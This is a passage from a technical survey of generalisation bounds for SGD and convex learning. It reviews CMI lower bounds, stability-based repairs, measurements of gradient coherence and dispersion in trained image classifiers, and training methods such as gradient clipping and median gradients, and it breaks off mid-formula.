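*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in high enough dimension, every algorithm that learns to accuracy $\epsilon$ has a conditional mutual information (CMI) of at least order $1/\epsilon^2$ on some distribution. For strongly convex losses, the lower bound is of order $1/\epsilon$. Both rates match the number of examples that the best algorithms need, so a sample-efficient learner's CMI on these distributions is a constant fraction of the number of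 examples $n$, and its CMI generalisation bound does not shrink as $n$ grows.

An algorithm can lower its CMI by training on only $k$ randomly chosen examples. Its CMI is then at most of order $k$, but its excess loss is of order $1/\sqrt k$. The best compromise is $k=\sqrt n$, which makes both the CMI bound and the excess loss of order $n^{-1/4}$. For a million examples that is about 0.03, compared with 0.001 for an algorithm that uses all of them. The lower bound shows that no other way of limiting information improves on this rate.

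Attias and colleagues also use the information to construct an attack. An adversary who knows the data distribution sees the trained parameters and one example, and must decide whether the example was in the training set. For every efficient learner, there is a distribution on which the adversary correctly identifies a constant fraction of the training set and rarely mistakes a fresh example for a training example.

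For learners that stay in the ball, the hard problem has the linear loss $-\langle w,z\rangle$, again with coordinates $\pm1/\sqrt d$. With 100 unbiased examples and $d=50{,}000$, the minimiser of the training loss is the sample mean scaled to length 1. Its inner product is about 0.1 with a training example and about 0 with a fresh one, with standard deviation 0.0045. This gap is 22 standard deviations, so a threshold on the inner product identifies nearly every training example.

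Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, argue that these results do not reveal a limit of information bounds in general. They project the trained parameters onto a random subspace of much lower dimension, round them, and measure the CMI of the result. Their bound adds the amount by which this compression changes the generalisation gap. On the problems of Attias and colleagues, it gives a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. They also report that an earlier bound based on lossy compression gives $1/n$ on the counterexample of Haghifam and colleagues.

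They conclude from this that memorisation is unnecessary for good generalisation, because every algorithm has a compressed counterpart that does not memorise and has a comparable gap. Compression repairs the bound on the gap, but a comparable gap does not imply a comparable test loss. Attias and colleagues prove that every efficient learner must memorise on their hard problems, so the compressed algorithm cannot be efficient on them.

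### The repair through stability

Peng and colleagues report that Wang and Mao's combination of CMI bounds with replace-one stability handles all convex Lipschitz problems on a ball. Their own argument is simpler and uses their omniscient trajectory, which shifts the path by an amount that may depend on the whole training run.

Let $Z_{-i}$ be the training set without example $i$, and let $A_i$ be a shift of the last iterate. The argument starts from a bound that treats one example at a time and keeps the others fixed:

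$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{gen}\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(&2Cr\sqrt{2\,I(W_T+A_i;Z_i\,|\,Z_{-i})}\\&+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(W_T+A_i,Z_i)-\ell(W_T,Z_i)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(W_T+A_i)-L(W_T)\big]\Big).\end{aligned}$$

Now choose the shift that moves $W_T$ to its average over all possible values of example $i$:

$$W_T+A_i=\mathbb{E}[W_T\,|\,Z_{-i}].$$

This point stays in the ball because the ball is convex. Once the other examples are known it is a constant, so it contains no information about $Z_i$ and the square root is zero. Each of the two remaining changes in loss is at most $C$ times the length of the shift, which leaves

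$$\mathrm{gen}\le\frac{2C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big\|W_T-\mathbb{E}[W_T\,|\,Z_{-i}]\big\|\le\frac{2C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big\|W_T-W_T^{(i)}\big\|.$$

Here $W_T^{(i)}$ is the last iterate after retraining with a fresh draw in place of example $i$. The right-hand inequality holds because the expected distance to an average is at most the expected distance to an independent draw.

The repair yields replace-one stability. For gradient descent, the stability result of Bassily and others then gives a bound of $8C^2\eta\sqrt T+8C^2\eta T/n$. With $T=n^2$ steps and $\eta=r/(Cn^{3/2})$, this equals $16Cr/\sqrt n$, which is the optimal rate. But the swap identity gives the same bound directly with half the constant, so the information-theoretic step only adds a factor of 2 here. Peng and colleagues also note that the information-theoretic part vanishes.

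For the sample mean of 100 examples in a million dimensions, the shift replaces $z_i/100$ with its expected value and has length 0.01. With $C=4$, the repaired bound is 0.08, compared with a true gap of 0.02 and a mutual information bound of 492.

Peng and colleagues extend the repair to any algorithm whose excess test loss is at most $\epsilon$ and whose training loss is within order $\epsilon$ of its minimum, and bound the gap by order $\epsilon+Cr/\sqrt n$. This bound can also be proved without information theory. Koren and colleagues prove that for convex Lipschitz losses the lowest training loss is, on average, at most $8Cr/\sqrt n$ below the lowest test loss. An algorithm whose test loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best therefore has a gap of at most $\epsilon+8Cr/\sqrt n$. The extension assumes low excess test loss, which a generalisation bound is supposed to explain.

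### Whether replace-one bounds are tight

The generalisation bounds depend on stability bounds, so it matters whether the stability bounds could be much smaller. For smooth convex losses and a constant learning rate $\eta$, Hardt and colleagues' bound is $2C^2\eta T/n$, and a linear loss in one dimension comes within a factor of 2 of it. Let $z$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the loss be $-Czw$ plus a constant large enough to keep it nonnegative wherever SGD can reach. Each step adds $\eta Cz$ to the parameter $w$. The test loss doesn't depend on $w$, while the training loss falls on average as $w$ follows the training examples, and the expected gap is exactly $C^2\eta T/n$.

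In this example every $w$ has the same test loss, so the gap does no harm. In *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023) ask when long training must increase the test loss itself. They note that a 2022 lower bound on the uniform stability of SGD doesn't directly answer this. Their theorems concern the average of the iterates.

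Outside the interpolation regime, when no single parameter vector minimises the loss on every example, their worst-case excess test loss is of order

$$\frac1{\eta T}+\frac{\eta T}{n},$$

which matches the upper bound from stability. The left-hand term is the cost of training too little. The other comes from the sampling error in the training gradient, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$ and makes the iterate drift by about $\eta/\sqrt n$ per step. After $T$ steps the drift is about $\eta T/\sqrt n$. If the test loss has curvature of order $1/(\eta T)$, too little to pull the iterate back in that time, the drift costs order $\eta T/n$. One parameter is enough for this. With 10,000 examples and constants ignored, stopping at $\eta T=100$ gives 0.02, while training a hundred times longer gives 1.

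In the interpolation regime, the answer depends on the length of training.

| Total training $\eta T$ | Lower bound on excess test loss | Upper bound from stability |
|---|---|---|
| Up to order $n$ | $\frac1{\eta T}+\frac1n+\frac{\eta T}{n^2}$ | $\frac1{\eta T}+\frac{\eta}{n}+\frac{\eta T}{n^2}$ |
| Beyond order $n$ | $\frac1{\eta T}+\frac1n$ | $\frac1{\eta T}+\frac{\eta}{n}+\frac{\eta T}{n^2}$ |

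The upper and lower bounds agree for short training with a learning rate of order 1, but they can differ greatly for long training. At $\eta T=n^2$, for example, the upper bound is a constant and the lower bound is of order $1/n$. Zhang, Teng and Zhang conjecture that the upper bound is too large, and support this with one-dimensional convex problems and high-dimensional linear regression.

The conference abstract of Zhang, Teng and Zhang's *Generalization Lower Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization* reports that longer training may not hurt in the interpolation regime, but two sentences later reports that it does. The lower bound in the 2023 version does not grow with $\eta T$, so it gives no evidence that longer training hurts, and the conjecture suggests that it does not.

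### Good test loss with a bad fit

Without smoothness, even stability can fail. In the problem of Koren and colleagues, one pass of SGD reaches nearly the best test loss but fits the training data badly. Their construction gives each example a long list of zeros and ones in which ones are rare, and uses the loss

$$\ell(w,z)=\|z\odot w\|+\phi(w,z),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A typical fresh example is zero on almost every coordinate, so the test loss is close to zero throughout the ball.

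There are enough coordinates that, at every step $t$, some equal 1 in every example SGD has already used. The function $\phi$ has extra dimensions in which the iterate records these coordinates. It also has a kink with several subgradients (slopes of lines that touch the graph from below), and the proof uses the one that moves a recorded coordinate from 0 to $-\eta$. That step increases the loss on all the earlier examples. Later examples are almost certainly zero on that coordinate, so no later gradient corrects it.

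After $n$ steps, example $i$ has ones on about $n-i$ of the damaged coordinates and a loss of about $\eta\sqrt{n-i}$. The average loss over the training set is about $\frac23\eta\sqrt n$, which is about $2/3$ at the standard learning rate $\eta = 1/\sqrt n$, although $w=0$ achieves zero. The result holds for the last iterate and for the average of any final stretch of iterates.

Since the gap is large and negative, a bound on its absolute value cannot explain the low test loss. A one-sided bound doesn't help either. Koren and colleagues prove that test loss minus training loss is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$ for every convex Lipschitz problem at this learning rate, but with a training loss of $2/3$, this only shows that the test loss is at most $2/3 + O(1/\sqrt n)$.

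The failure depends on SGD using each example once. If SGD draws $n$ examples from the training set with replacement, Koren and colleagues show that a weighted average of the iterates, with more weight on early ones, has a small excess test loss and a gap of order $1/\sqrt n$. At step $t$ the next draw is an unseen example with probability $1-(t-1)/n$, and the proof uses this mixture of old and new examples. They do not prove the same result for the last iterate.

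The constant gap also depends on the kinks in the loss. For smooth convex losses, Hardt and colleagues' bound after one pass at learning rate $1/\sqrt n$ is $2C^2/\sqrt n$, so the gap cannot stay constant as $n$ grows. Without smoothness, making the loss strongly convex by adding the penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ and using the usual step sizes $1/(\lambda t)$ still leaves a gap of order $1/(\lambda\sqrt n)$. Reducing the gap to $1/\sqrt n$ this way requires $\lambda$ of at least order 1, and a penalty that strong spoils the test loss.

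Koren and colleagues found the opposite behaviour when the loss is convex only on average over examples. SGD can then fit the training data much better than the test data, with a gap of order $\eta^2n$, which is constant when $\eta=1/\sqrt n$. The test loss is still close to the best possible.

### From convex problems to networks

The constructions differ greatly in how many parameters they need.

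| Result | Algorithm | Loss | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haghifam and colleagues | Gradient descent, last iterate | Convex with kinks | $\frac32n^22^n$ |
| Livni | Any accurate learner | Squared distance | Information grows in proportion to $d$ |
| Attias and colleagues | Any efficient learner | Linear, if the output stays in the ball | At least order $n^2\log n$ |
| Koren and colleagues | One pass of SGD, each example used once | Convex with kinks | At least $2^{4n\log n}$ |
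| Zhang, Teng and Zhang, no common minimiser | SGD or gradient descent, averaged | Smooth and convex | 1 |

The construction of Koren and colleagues needs more than $10^{500}$ parameters for 100 examples. Even a construction with $n^2\log n$ parameters would need about 27 billion for 50,000 examples, while the image classifier of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had 1.6 million. These theorems therefore don't prove that a typical image classifier must memorise or underfit.

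These counterexamples limit what a general theorem can guarantee. Livni's problem has a bounded, smooth and strongly convex loss, so it meets nearly every assumption in the information-theoretic literature, yet mutual-information bounds still fail on it. A proof that such a bound is small for neural networks must therefore use some property of the networks or their data that Livni's problem lacks.

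Livni's problem may not represent trained networks well because its curvature is different. Its Hessian is $2I$, so noise of a given size raises the loss equally in every direction, and each direction carries its own information about the sample. In trained networks, as Peng and colleagues note, most directions are nearly flat and only a few are sharp, so noise whose size varies by direction could do better. Haghifam and colleagues think their result casts some doubt on Gaussian noise as a tool for studying deep learning, but they considered only noise of the same size in every direction. Peng and colleagues did not know whether varying the size by direction would repair the bound on that counterexample.

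The positive results do not transfer to deep networks any better. The repair uses a stability result for gradient descent that relies on convexity, and a deep network's loss is not convex. Networks that fit every training example resemble the interpolation regime, but the effect of very long training in that regime is unsettled even for smooth convex losses.

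## Measurements on trained networks

A bound that fails on a constructed problem may still be informative about ordinary networks. Researchers have tested this by computing the quantities in the bounds during training and comparing them with the measured generalisation gap. One important test can be done without a bound, by training once with the true labels and once with random labels.

### The random-label test

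Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, as percentages, without data augmentation or weight decay. Random guessing would get 10 per cent of the test images right.

| Network | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy | Gap, true / random |
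|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100 / 85.75 | 100 / 9.78 | 14 / 90 |
| AlexNet | 100 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 | 24 / 90 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 100 / 52.39 | 100 / 10.48 | 48 / 90 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 100 / 50.51 | 99.34 / 10.61 | 49 / 89 |

Random labels increased training time only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, Inception still fitted the whole training set, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

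A bound that depends only on the step sizes, the number of steps and worst-case constants has the same value for true and random labels if training takes the same number of steps. To be valid for the Inception network on random labels, it must be at least about 0.90, so it is at least that large for the true labels too, where the actual generalisation gap is 0.14.

By the same reasoning, the uniform stability constant $\epsilon$ for this training procedure is at least about 0.90, so no analysis of SGD can prove a smaller value. Chatterjee and Zielinski also interpret the experiment as showing that, in practice, people run SGD for so long that it is no longer stable on all data.

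*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label experiment rules out the possibility that SGD reaches only a small and simple part of the set of models the network can represent. If the reachable models formed a simple class, their training and test errors would stay close together. Test error on random labels is bound to be high, so training error would also be high, but it is almost zero.

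### Coherence on real and random images

Chatterjee and Zielinski measured gradient coherence in a ResNet-50 during training on ImageNet. They repeated the run with every image replaced by Gaussian noise. Both runs used plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.5 and batches of 4,096, and both networks fitted their training data almost perfectly.

The measurements are of $m\alpha$, the coherence multiplied by the number of examples in the sample. This product is 1 if the gradients of all the examples are orthogonal and equally long. It is roughly the number of examples that benefit when SGD follows one example's gradient, including that example. In the "real" toy dataset with six features, it is 2.5, because a step along one example's gradient reduces the loss on three other examples by half as much as it reduces the loss on that example.

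In samples of 50,000 ImageNet examples, $m\alpha$ started near 1, rose to about 40 within the first few epochs (passes over the data) and fell back to about 1 at the end. It stayed around 20 while the training loss was falling. With noise images, $m\alpha$ followed a similar curve but usually stayed below 5, so it clearly distinguished the two datasets in this network.

This difference hardly changes the penalty in the coherence theorem, $\sqrt{2(1-\alpha)}$. In a sample of 50,000, a peak of 40 gives $\alpha=0.0008$ and a penalty of 1.4136, while a value of 5 gives $\alpha=0.0001$ and a penalty of 1.4141. The penalties differ by less than 0.04 per cent. As in the toy example, the formula can distinguish the datasets only through training time, which was shorter for the real images because the network learned them in fewer epochs.

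Also, no level of coherence separates learning from memorising. In an AlexNet trained on noise images, $m\alpha$ reached 40, the same peak as in the ResNet-50 on real photographs. AlexNet's peak on real images was more than twice as high and came much earlier in training. Measurements by layer partly explain this. On noise, $m\alpha$ was about 1 in the first convolutional layer, so each image pushed those weights in its own direction, while the fully connected layers near the output had high coherence. The low value in the first layer is not visible in the figure for the whole network, which is a weighted average over the layers.

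In another experiment, Chatterjee and Zielinski built an easy dataset from ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 reliably learns early and a hard dataset from photographs that it learns late, each with 500,000 training and 50,000 test examples. The easy set had higher coherence and a smaller generalisation gap. A network trained on the hard set classified 17 per cent of the easy test examples correctly, compared with 71 per cent for a network trained on the easy set.

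Chatterjee and Zielinski selected the easy examples because they were learned quickly, and high coherence speeds up learning, so some association between easiness and coherence was to be expected. An alternative explanation is that easy examples are easier to fit individually. To check this, they trained networks on single examples and found no statistically significant difference in the number of steps required.

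These comparisons change the images or select among them. Random labels on real photographs would match Zhang and colleagues' test more closely, because the images would still share edges, textures and colours.

### Sensitivity and dispersion during training

Wang and Mao made the first detailed measurements of the 2021 bound's terms in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, though these are now mainly of historical interest. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units on MNIST and an AlexNet on CIFAR-10, in batches of 60 and without weight decay or batch normalisation. They estimated the gradient sensitivity at each step by adding 20 random noise vectors to the parameters.

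Sensitivity grew throughout training while dispersion generally shrank, so the sensitivity term eventually dominated the 2021 trajectory term unless the virtual noise was very small. Much of this growth comes from the accumulating virtual noise and may not reflect any property of the network.

This experiment fixed the training set, the starting point and the order of the batches. The dispersions in the 2021 theorem and in Wang and Mao's theorem therefore have the same estimate, so dropping the sensitivity term was certain to make the trajectory term smaller, and the experiment measured only by how much.

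A fairer comparison used a tenth of MNIST and 20 runs with different random seeds. Wang and Mao's dispersion, which also includes variation between runs, was much larger than the 2021 dispersion early in training and almost equal to it later. With virtual noise of standard deviation 0.01 per step, the 2021 trajectory term was smaller than Wang and Mao's until the accumulated sensitivity grew too large.

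Dispersion did not always shrink steadily. With noisy labels it went through three phases:

1. It fell quickly and stayed low while training and test accuracy rose together.
2. It rose to a peak while the two accuracies moved apart and the network began to memorise wrong labels.
3. It fell again as the network finished fitting the training set.

A bound that sums dispersion can therefore register memorisation, because the rise in the middle of training stays in the sum.

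Dispersion can rise without a fall in test accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the original labels, AlexNet went through the same three phases, but test accuracy did not drop in the middle one. On clean MNIST, dispersion simply decayed. Wang and Mao conjecture that memorising correct labels does not hurt performance on new examples.

Dispersion also depends heavily on the size of the gradients. For a single example,

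$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\ell(w,Z)-\bar g(w)\|^2=(1-\alpha(w))\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\ell(w,Z)\|^2.$$

At the ResNet-50's peak, $\alpha$ is 0.0008, so dispersion is 99.92 per cent of the mean squared gradient length. When coherence is this low, a plot of dispersion is nearly a plot of gradient length and gives little information about whether the examples' gradients point in similar directions. Coherence removes the effect of length, so the two measurements can look very different over the same run.

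### Width and label noise

Wang and Mao also computed their optimised bound, which multiplies dispersion along the path by the curvature at its end. In both networks, the bound and the measured gap fell as width increased, and rose as more of the training and test labels were replaced with random ones. A bound based on the number of parameters would have risen with width.

The result for label noise fits the random-label test well, but the gradients may not fully explain it. Wang and Mao trained until the network fitted every label, which takes longer when more labels are wrong. At the same average dispersion and curvature, doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by $4^{1/3}\approx1.6$. They also set the subgaussian constant $R$ to half the range of losses observed in training, and wrong labels can produce very large losses. A formula containing little more than training time and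 the largest loss might therefore have shown some of the same trend. Comparing the bounds at equal numbers of steps and the same $R$ would test this.

### Batch size and learning rate

Smaller batches and higher learning rates often lead to flatter minima and smaller generalisation gaps, but they tend to increase the trajectory term. As with the 2021 corollary, cutting the batch size tenfold at a fixed learning rate and number of epochs makes the optimised bound about ten times as large, unless the gradients or the curvature change enough to compensate.

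Wang and Mao saw part of this compensation. Smaller batches increased their trajectory term and decreased their flatness term, and changing the learning rate also moved the two terms in opposite directions. They did not determine which effect was larger.

Peng and colleagues trained six ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for each combination of batch size and learning rate. As the batch size fell, the measured generalisation gap shrank but Wang and Mao's bound rose. The bound's flatness term followed the gap to some extent, but its trajectory term did not, and the trajectory term outweighed the flatness term.

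The six networks started from the same weights and trained for 200 epochs on different sixths of the data. The paper gives 10,000 examples per network, which matches a sixth of MNIST, but a sixth of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would be about 8,300. Test accuracy was fairly low, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. They left out runs that reached less than 95 per cent training accuracy, so the comparison covers only networks that fitted their training data.

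Peng and colleagues' own bound, which first shifts the path, tracked the generalisation gap over both batch size and learning rate and came within a few per cent of it. With the shift, its trajectory term fell with batch size, as the gap did, but it still rose with the learning rate while the gap shrank. They suggest that a higher learning rate spreads the final weights of different runs further apart, and that this outweighs the gain in flatness. The spread hardly depended on batch size, so flatness could have the larger effect when batch size varied.

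The wrong direction barely affects the total because the trajectory term is so small. The term is of order 1 in Wang and Mao's bound, 0.01 in the version of Neu and colleagues' bound that adds noise only to the last iterate, and $10^{-8}$ in the new bound. The first reduction comes mostly from gradients that cancel. If 10,000 steps of length 1 point in unrelated directions, they move the parameters a distance of only about 100. With the same total noise, the quantity inside the square root is then 10,000 times smaller when the proof uses only the endpoint. If all the steps pointed the same way, using only the endpoint would not reduce this quantity.

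### A bound made mostly of its penalty

At $\lambda=10^9$, where the new bound is closest to the generalisation gap, nearly all of the bound's value is the penalty that Peng and colleagues estimate from population gradients. As explained earlier, this makes the bound's agreement with the gap only weak evidence that the training path explains the gap.

The same caution applies to the wider tests. With a large $\lambda$, the bound also followed the generalisation gap when Peng and colleagues varied the amount of training data, the share of wrong labels, the width, the depth and the weight decay. Some older bounds did not reflect the improvement from stronger weight decay.

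Another test multiplied the weights of a trained two-layer MNIST network by a constant, which leaves every predicted class unchanged but alters the curvature and the loss. Larger weights increased the generalisation gap, because the loss rose quickly on the roughly 4 per cent of test images that were misclassified. The gap had been expected to shrink, since larger weights make the network more confident in answers that are mostly right. It did shrink, once the weights were large enough, when the loss counted only correctly classified images. With a suitable $\lambda$, the new bound followed the gap in both cases, even where the gap was negative, while the older bounds changed only slightly or in the wrong direction.

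### How much noise the bounds need

The best noise level shows a weakness in the numerical values of the older bounds. The table gives the standard deviation of the total noise that each bound adds to every parameter of the last iterate. It uses Peng and colleagues' average noise variances from the experiments on batch size and learning rate, and their round figure of 10,000 training steps.

| Bound | Best noise variance per step | Total noise per parameter |
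|---|---|---|
| Wang and Mao, summed over the path | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.39 |
| Neu and colleagues, last iterate only | $1.4\times10^{-6}$ | 0.12 |
| Peng and colleagues, $\lambda=1$ | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | 0.054 |
| Peng and colleagues, $\lambda=10^3$ | $4.4\times10^{-9}$ | 0.0066 |
| Peng and colleagues, $\lambda=10^9$ | $1.9\times10^{-10}$ | 0.0014 |

A common random initialisation gives the weights in the widest layers of a ResNet-18 a standard deviation of about 0.02, so noise of 0.39 would be about 20 times as large. Calculating the flatness term assumes that the loss is still quadratic when the weights are perturbed this much, so the result may be a poor estimate of the term in the theorem.

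Wang and Mao dropped the test-loss curvature by assuming that noise does not lower the test loss. Peng and colleagues restored it to the older bounds, using a Hessian estimated from validation data. The trace of this Hessian was positive, as assumed, but orders of magnitude larger than the trace on the training data. This made the flatness term negative, and choosing the best noise level gave a bound of minus infinity.

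That result is impossible, and Peng and colleagues attribute it to the quadratic approximation. They then took the absolute value of the flatness term, as the published theorems do. This made the older bounds looser, and for large batches or low learning rates their flatness terms moved in the wrong direction as batch size changed. The flatness term's earlier success therefore depended partly on leaving out the test loss. The extra information helped the older bounds follow the generalisation gap only when weight decay was varied.

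These measurements are also relevant to flat minima, because the loss around a trained network can be flat on the training examples and much sharper on new ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that curvature has its own generalisation gap, which small batches and high learning rates may also reduce.

### Estimates from a few runs and samples

The theorems average over all possible training sets, but each experiment has only a few runs. Peng and colleagues estimate the mean movement for each of their six networks from the other five. For an ordinary variance, this makes the average squared deviation 20 per cent too large, because the mean of five runs has sampling error. The trajectory term enters the new bound through a cube root, so the resulting overestimate is only about 6 per cent. An unbiased estimate exists, but it would need twice as many of the most demanding calculations, which involve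 the inverse of the Hessian.

In *Two Facets of SDE Under an Information-Theoretic Lens*, Wang and Mao used more runs but very small samples for the gradients. They trained a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and on 25,000 images from SVHN (photographed house numbers), and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ten random seeds each. They estimated the gradient covariances in their path bound from 100 training and 100 test examples. They used only the diagonal entries of the covariance matrices, which avoids the problem of singular matrices but ignores all correlations between parameters.

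The resulting bound was smaller than their 2022 bound. Among the bounds computed from the final state, those based only on the distance between weights grew with the training set, while the generalisation gap shrank. The version that includes the Hessian and the gradient covariance shrank as the gap did. In the experiments on batch size, including curvature also brought the bound's trend closer to the gap's.

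Population terms are a more basic problem than small samples, because anyone with enough held-out data to estimate a population gradient or Hessian could use the same data to measure the generalisation gap directly. With 10,000 held-out images, the standard error of a measured error rate is at most half a percentage point. A bound that needs validation data therefore can't replace a test set. It might still help explain generalisation if its terms show which properties of training keep the gap small. Peng and colleagues consider the reliance on population gradients the main limitation of their bound, because it prevents a training method from providing a guarantee for its own result.

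For noise that adapts to the training history, Partohaghighi includes an optional numerical illustration, which uses proxies for the bound.

### Following a trend and giving a useful number

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, has no upper limit, so it need not satisfy the subgaussian assumption. Peng and colleagues train with ordinary cross-entropy but cap it when they measure the generalisation gap and the bound. For ten classes, their cap is $12\log10\approx27.6$, so the capped loss satisfies the assumption with $R\approx13.8$.

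A non-vacuous bound on the gap for this loss can still be far too large to be useful. The cap allows a gap of up to 27.6, so a bound of 20 counts as non-vacuous, but a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3.

The values from the other experiments are harder to interpret. Wang and Mao (2022) set $R$ to half the range of the losses seen during training. The theorem requires $R$ to cover new examples and the noisy parameters in the proof as well, which this choice doesn't do. In the SDE experiments, Wang and Mao leave $R$ out and say that the plotted values do not represent the true size of the bounds. If $R$ were 13.8, the bounds would be almost 14 times the plotted values. The plots can still show which of two bounds is smaller, since both contain the same $R$, but not whether either is vacuous.

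Non-vacuous bounds exist for deep networks. Peng and colleagues credit the first numerical one to Dziugaite and Roy, who used the PAC-Bayes approach in 2017, and note that later work tightened such bounds and scaled them up. These bounds don't come from summing gradient statistics along the SGD path.

The experiments on path-based bounds and coherence used image classifiers, from small fully connected networks to a ResNet-50, and none used a transformer or a language model. The theory of Peng and colleagues formally covers Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, because it allows updates that depend on past gradients, but they tested it on SGD with momentum. Testing the bounds on language models would also require deciding what to count as $n$, because the theorems assume independent examples and neighbouring words in a document are not independent.

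## Training methods derived from the bounds

A quantity can correlate with the generalisation gap across many networks without causing it. A stronger test is to change training so that the quantity falls, then check whether the gap shrinks. Several researchers have tried this with quantities from the bounds, and some of the resulting training methods improve test accuracy.

### Clipping gradients when they grow

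Wang and Mao designed dynamic gradient clipping to reduce dispersion, which rises when a network starts to memorise noisy labels. The method compares the length of each minibatch gradient $g$ with a reference length $G$. If the gradient is longer, SGD uses a much shorter vector in the same direction:

$$g\;\to\;\alpha\,G\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\qquad\text{if }\|g\|>G.$$

The experiments use $\alpha=0.1$. The main text sets $G$ to the gradient's length a fixed number of steps earlier, but the algorithm in the appendix uses the length of the shortest gradient since clipping began. If successive gradients have lengths 1, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.9, the appendix version leaves the first two alone and shortens the other two to 0.08. Clipping can start automatically once the average gradient in an epoch is longer than in the epoch before.

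On MNIST with 20 per cent label noise, test accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent with clipping, whereas without it the network went on to memorise the wrong labels. Wang and Mao randomised a fifth of the test labels too, and a random label is right one time in ten, so a perfect classifier would score only about 82 per cent.

The method may work simply because it nearly stops training. If gradient lengths fluctuate at random with no trend, then after one epoch of clipping (1,000 steps at a batch size of 60), only about one step in 1,000 would produce a new shortest gradient. Clipping would shorten nearly all the others at least tenfold. Cutting the learning rate tenfold would lower the trajectory term by a similar amount, because that term contains the squared learning rate times the dispersion.

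Wang and Mao compared clipped training only with unclipped training, so their result doesn't show whether lower dispersion has any benefit beyond slowing SGD at the right moment. Comparing clipped training with runs that stop, or cut the learning rate, at the step where clipping begins would test this.

Clipping gave no significant improvement on clean data. AlexNet's dispersion also rises in the middle of training on clean CIFAR-10, so preventing that rise is apparently not enough to improve test accuracy.

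Xiong and colleagues tested the more common kind of clipping, which shortens a gradient only if its length exceeds a fixed threshold, here 5. They report less overfitting on CIFAR-10, but show it only as curves in a plot. It would help to know how often the gradients exceeded the threshold, because if they rarely did, clipping can't explain much of the reduction in overfitting.

They also state a bound in which the threshold replaces the dispersion. The printed formula leaves out a division by the number of parameters inside a logarithm, which makes the bound extremely loose. With a learning rate of 0.001, virtual noise of 0.005 per step, $R=1$ and a million parameters, the bound's trajectory term is about 830 after 50,000 steps. Wang and Mao's theorem with a zero reference gradient gives about 1 for the same run.

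### Replacing the average gradient with a median

Chatterjee and Zielinski call a direction weak if only a few training examples push the parameters that way. Their training methods suppress weak directions by replacing the average of the examples' gradients with a robust average, which limits the influence of extreme values.

The toy datasets with six features show the effect most clearly. In the "real" dataset, the median gradient is zero for each example's private weight, because the other three training examples don't use it, so only the shared weight grows. When it reaches 1, the loss is zero on both the training and test examples. In the "random" dataset, the median gradient is zero everywhere and the weights never move. The gap between training and test loss is zero there too, but both losses stay at 0.5.

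A milder version, winsorised SGD, treats each parameter separately. Before averaging the gradients in a minibatch, it moves any value below the $c$-th percentile or above the $(100-c)$-th percentile to that percentile. Setting $c=0$ gives ordinary SGD, and $c=50$ gives the median.

Chatterjee and Zielinski trained a small fully connected network on MNIST with values of $c$ from 0 to 8, randomising labels only in the training set. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank as $c$ rose, and random labels became harder to learn than true ones. But at $c=8$ training accuracy was below the share of correct labels (77.5 per cent with 25 per cent label noise), so the network had failed to learn some correctly labelled images. Strong winsorisation also made training unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell late in the run.

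Winsorising requires a separate gradient for every example, which takes too much computation on ImageNet. For their larger experiment, Chatterjee and Zielinski split each batch of 768 images into three micro-batches of 256 and took the median of the three average gradients, parameter by parameter. The comparison run used the same code, learning rate and micro-batches but averaged the three gradients. This is the best-controlled experiment in this section, because the two runs differ only in how they combine gradients.

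A ResNet-50 was trained for 90 epochs on ImageNet, with some or all of the training images replaced by Gaussian noise. The table gives accuracy gaps in percentage points.

| Training images | Gap with the average | Gap with the median | Training accuracy with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All real | 47.15 | 43.34 | Nearly 100% |
| Half noise | 77.13 | 25.90 | Below 50% |
| All noise | Nearly 100 | About 0 | About 0% |

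With half the images replaced by noise, the median run learned most of the real images and almost none of the noise. The gap between training and test accuracy fell by 51 points, nearly all because the run fitted less of the training data. Test accuracy hardly changed. It was about 23 per cent for ordinary SGD, which fitted nearly the whole training set, and at most about 24 per cent for the median run, which had a training accuracy below 50 per cent and a gap of 25.90 points.

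Test accuracy on real images seems to improve, since ordinary SGD reached about 53 per cent and the median run would exceed that if its training accuracy was above about 96 per cent.

Ordinary SGD also learned the noise images later than the real ones. Stopping it at the training accuracy the median run reached might therefore give a similar gap. This comparison would show whether the median does more than delay memorisation.

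The median also changes the amount of gradient noise. If the three micro-batch gradients were Gaussian with the same mean, their median would have the same mean as their average but 35 per cent more variance, about as much as the average over a batch of 570 images. It would not suppress weak directions, so the suppression has to come from skewed gradients, where a few examples dominate. Extra gradient noise is unlikely to explain why the network did not fit the noise images, but it could account for part of the four-point difference on real ones. An ordinary run with batches of 570 would test this.

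### Training for flatness under noise

The flatness term led Wang and Mao to a method that they call Gaussian model perturbation (GMP). It minimises

$$L_S(w)+\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[L_S(w+\delta)-L_S(w)\big],\qquad\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,s^2I),$$

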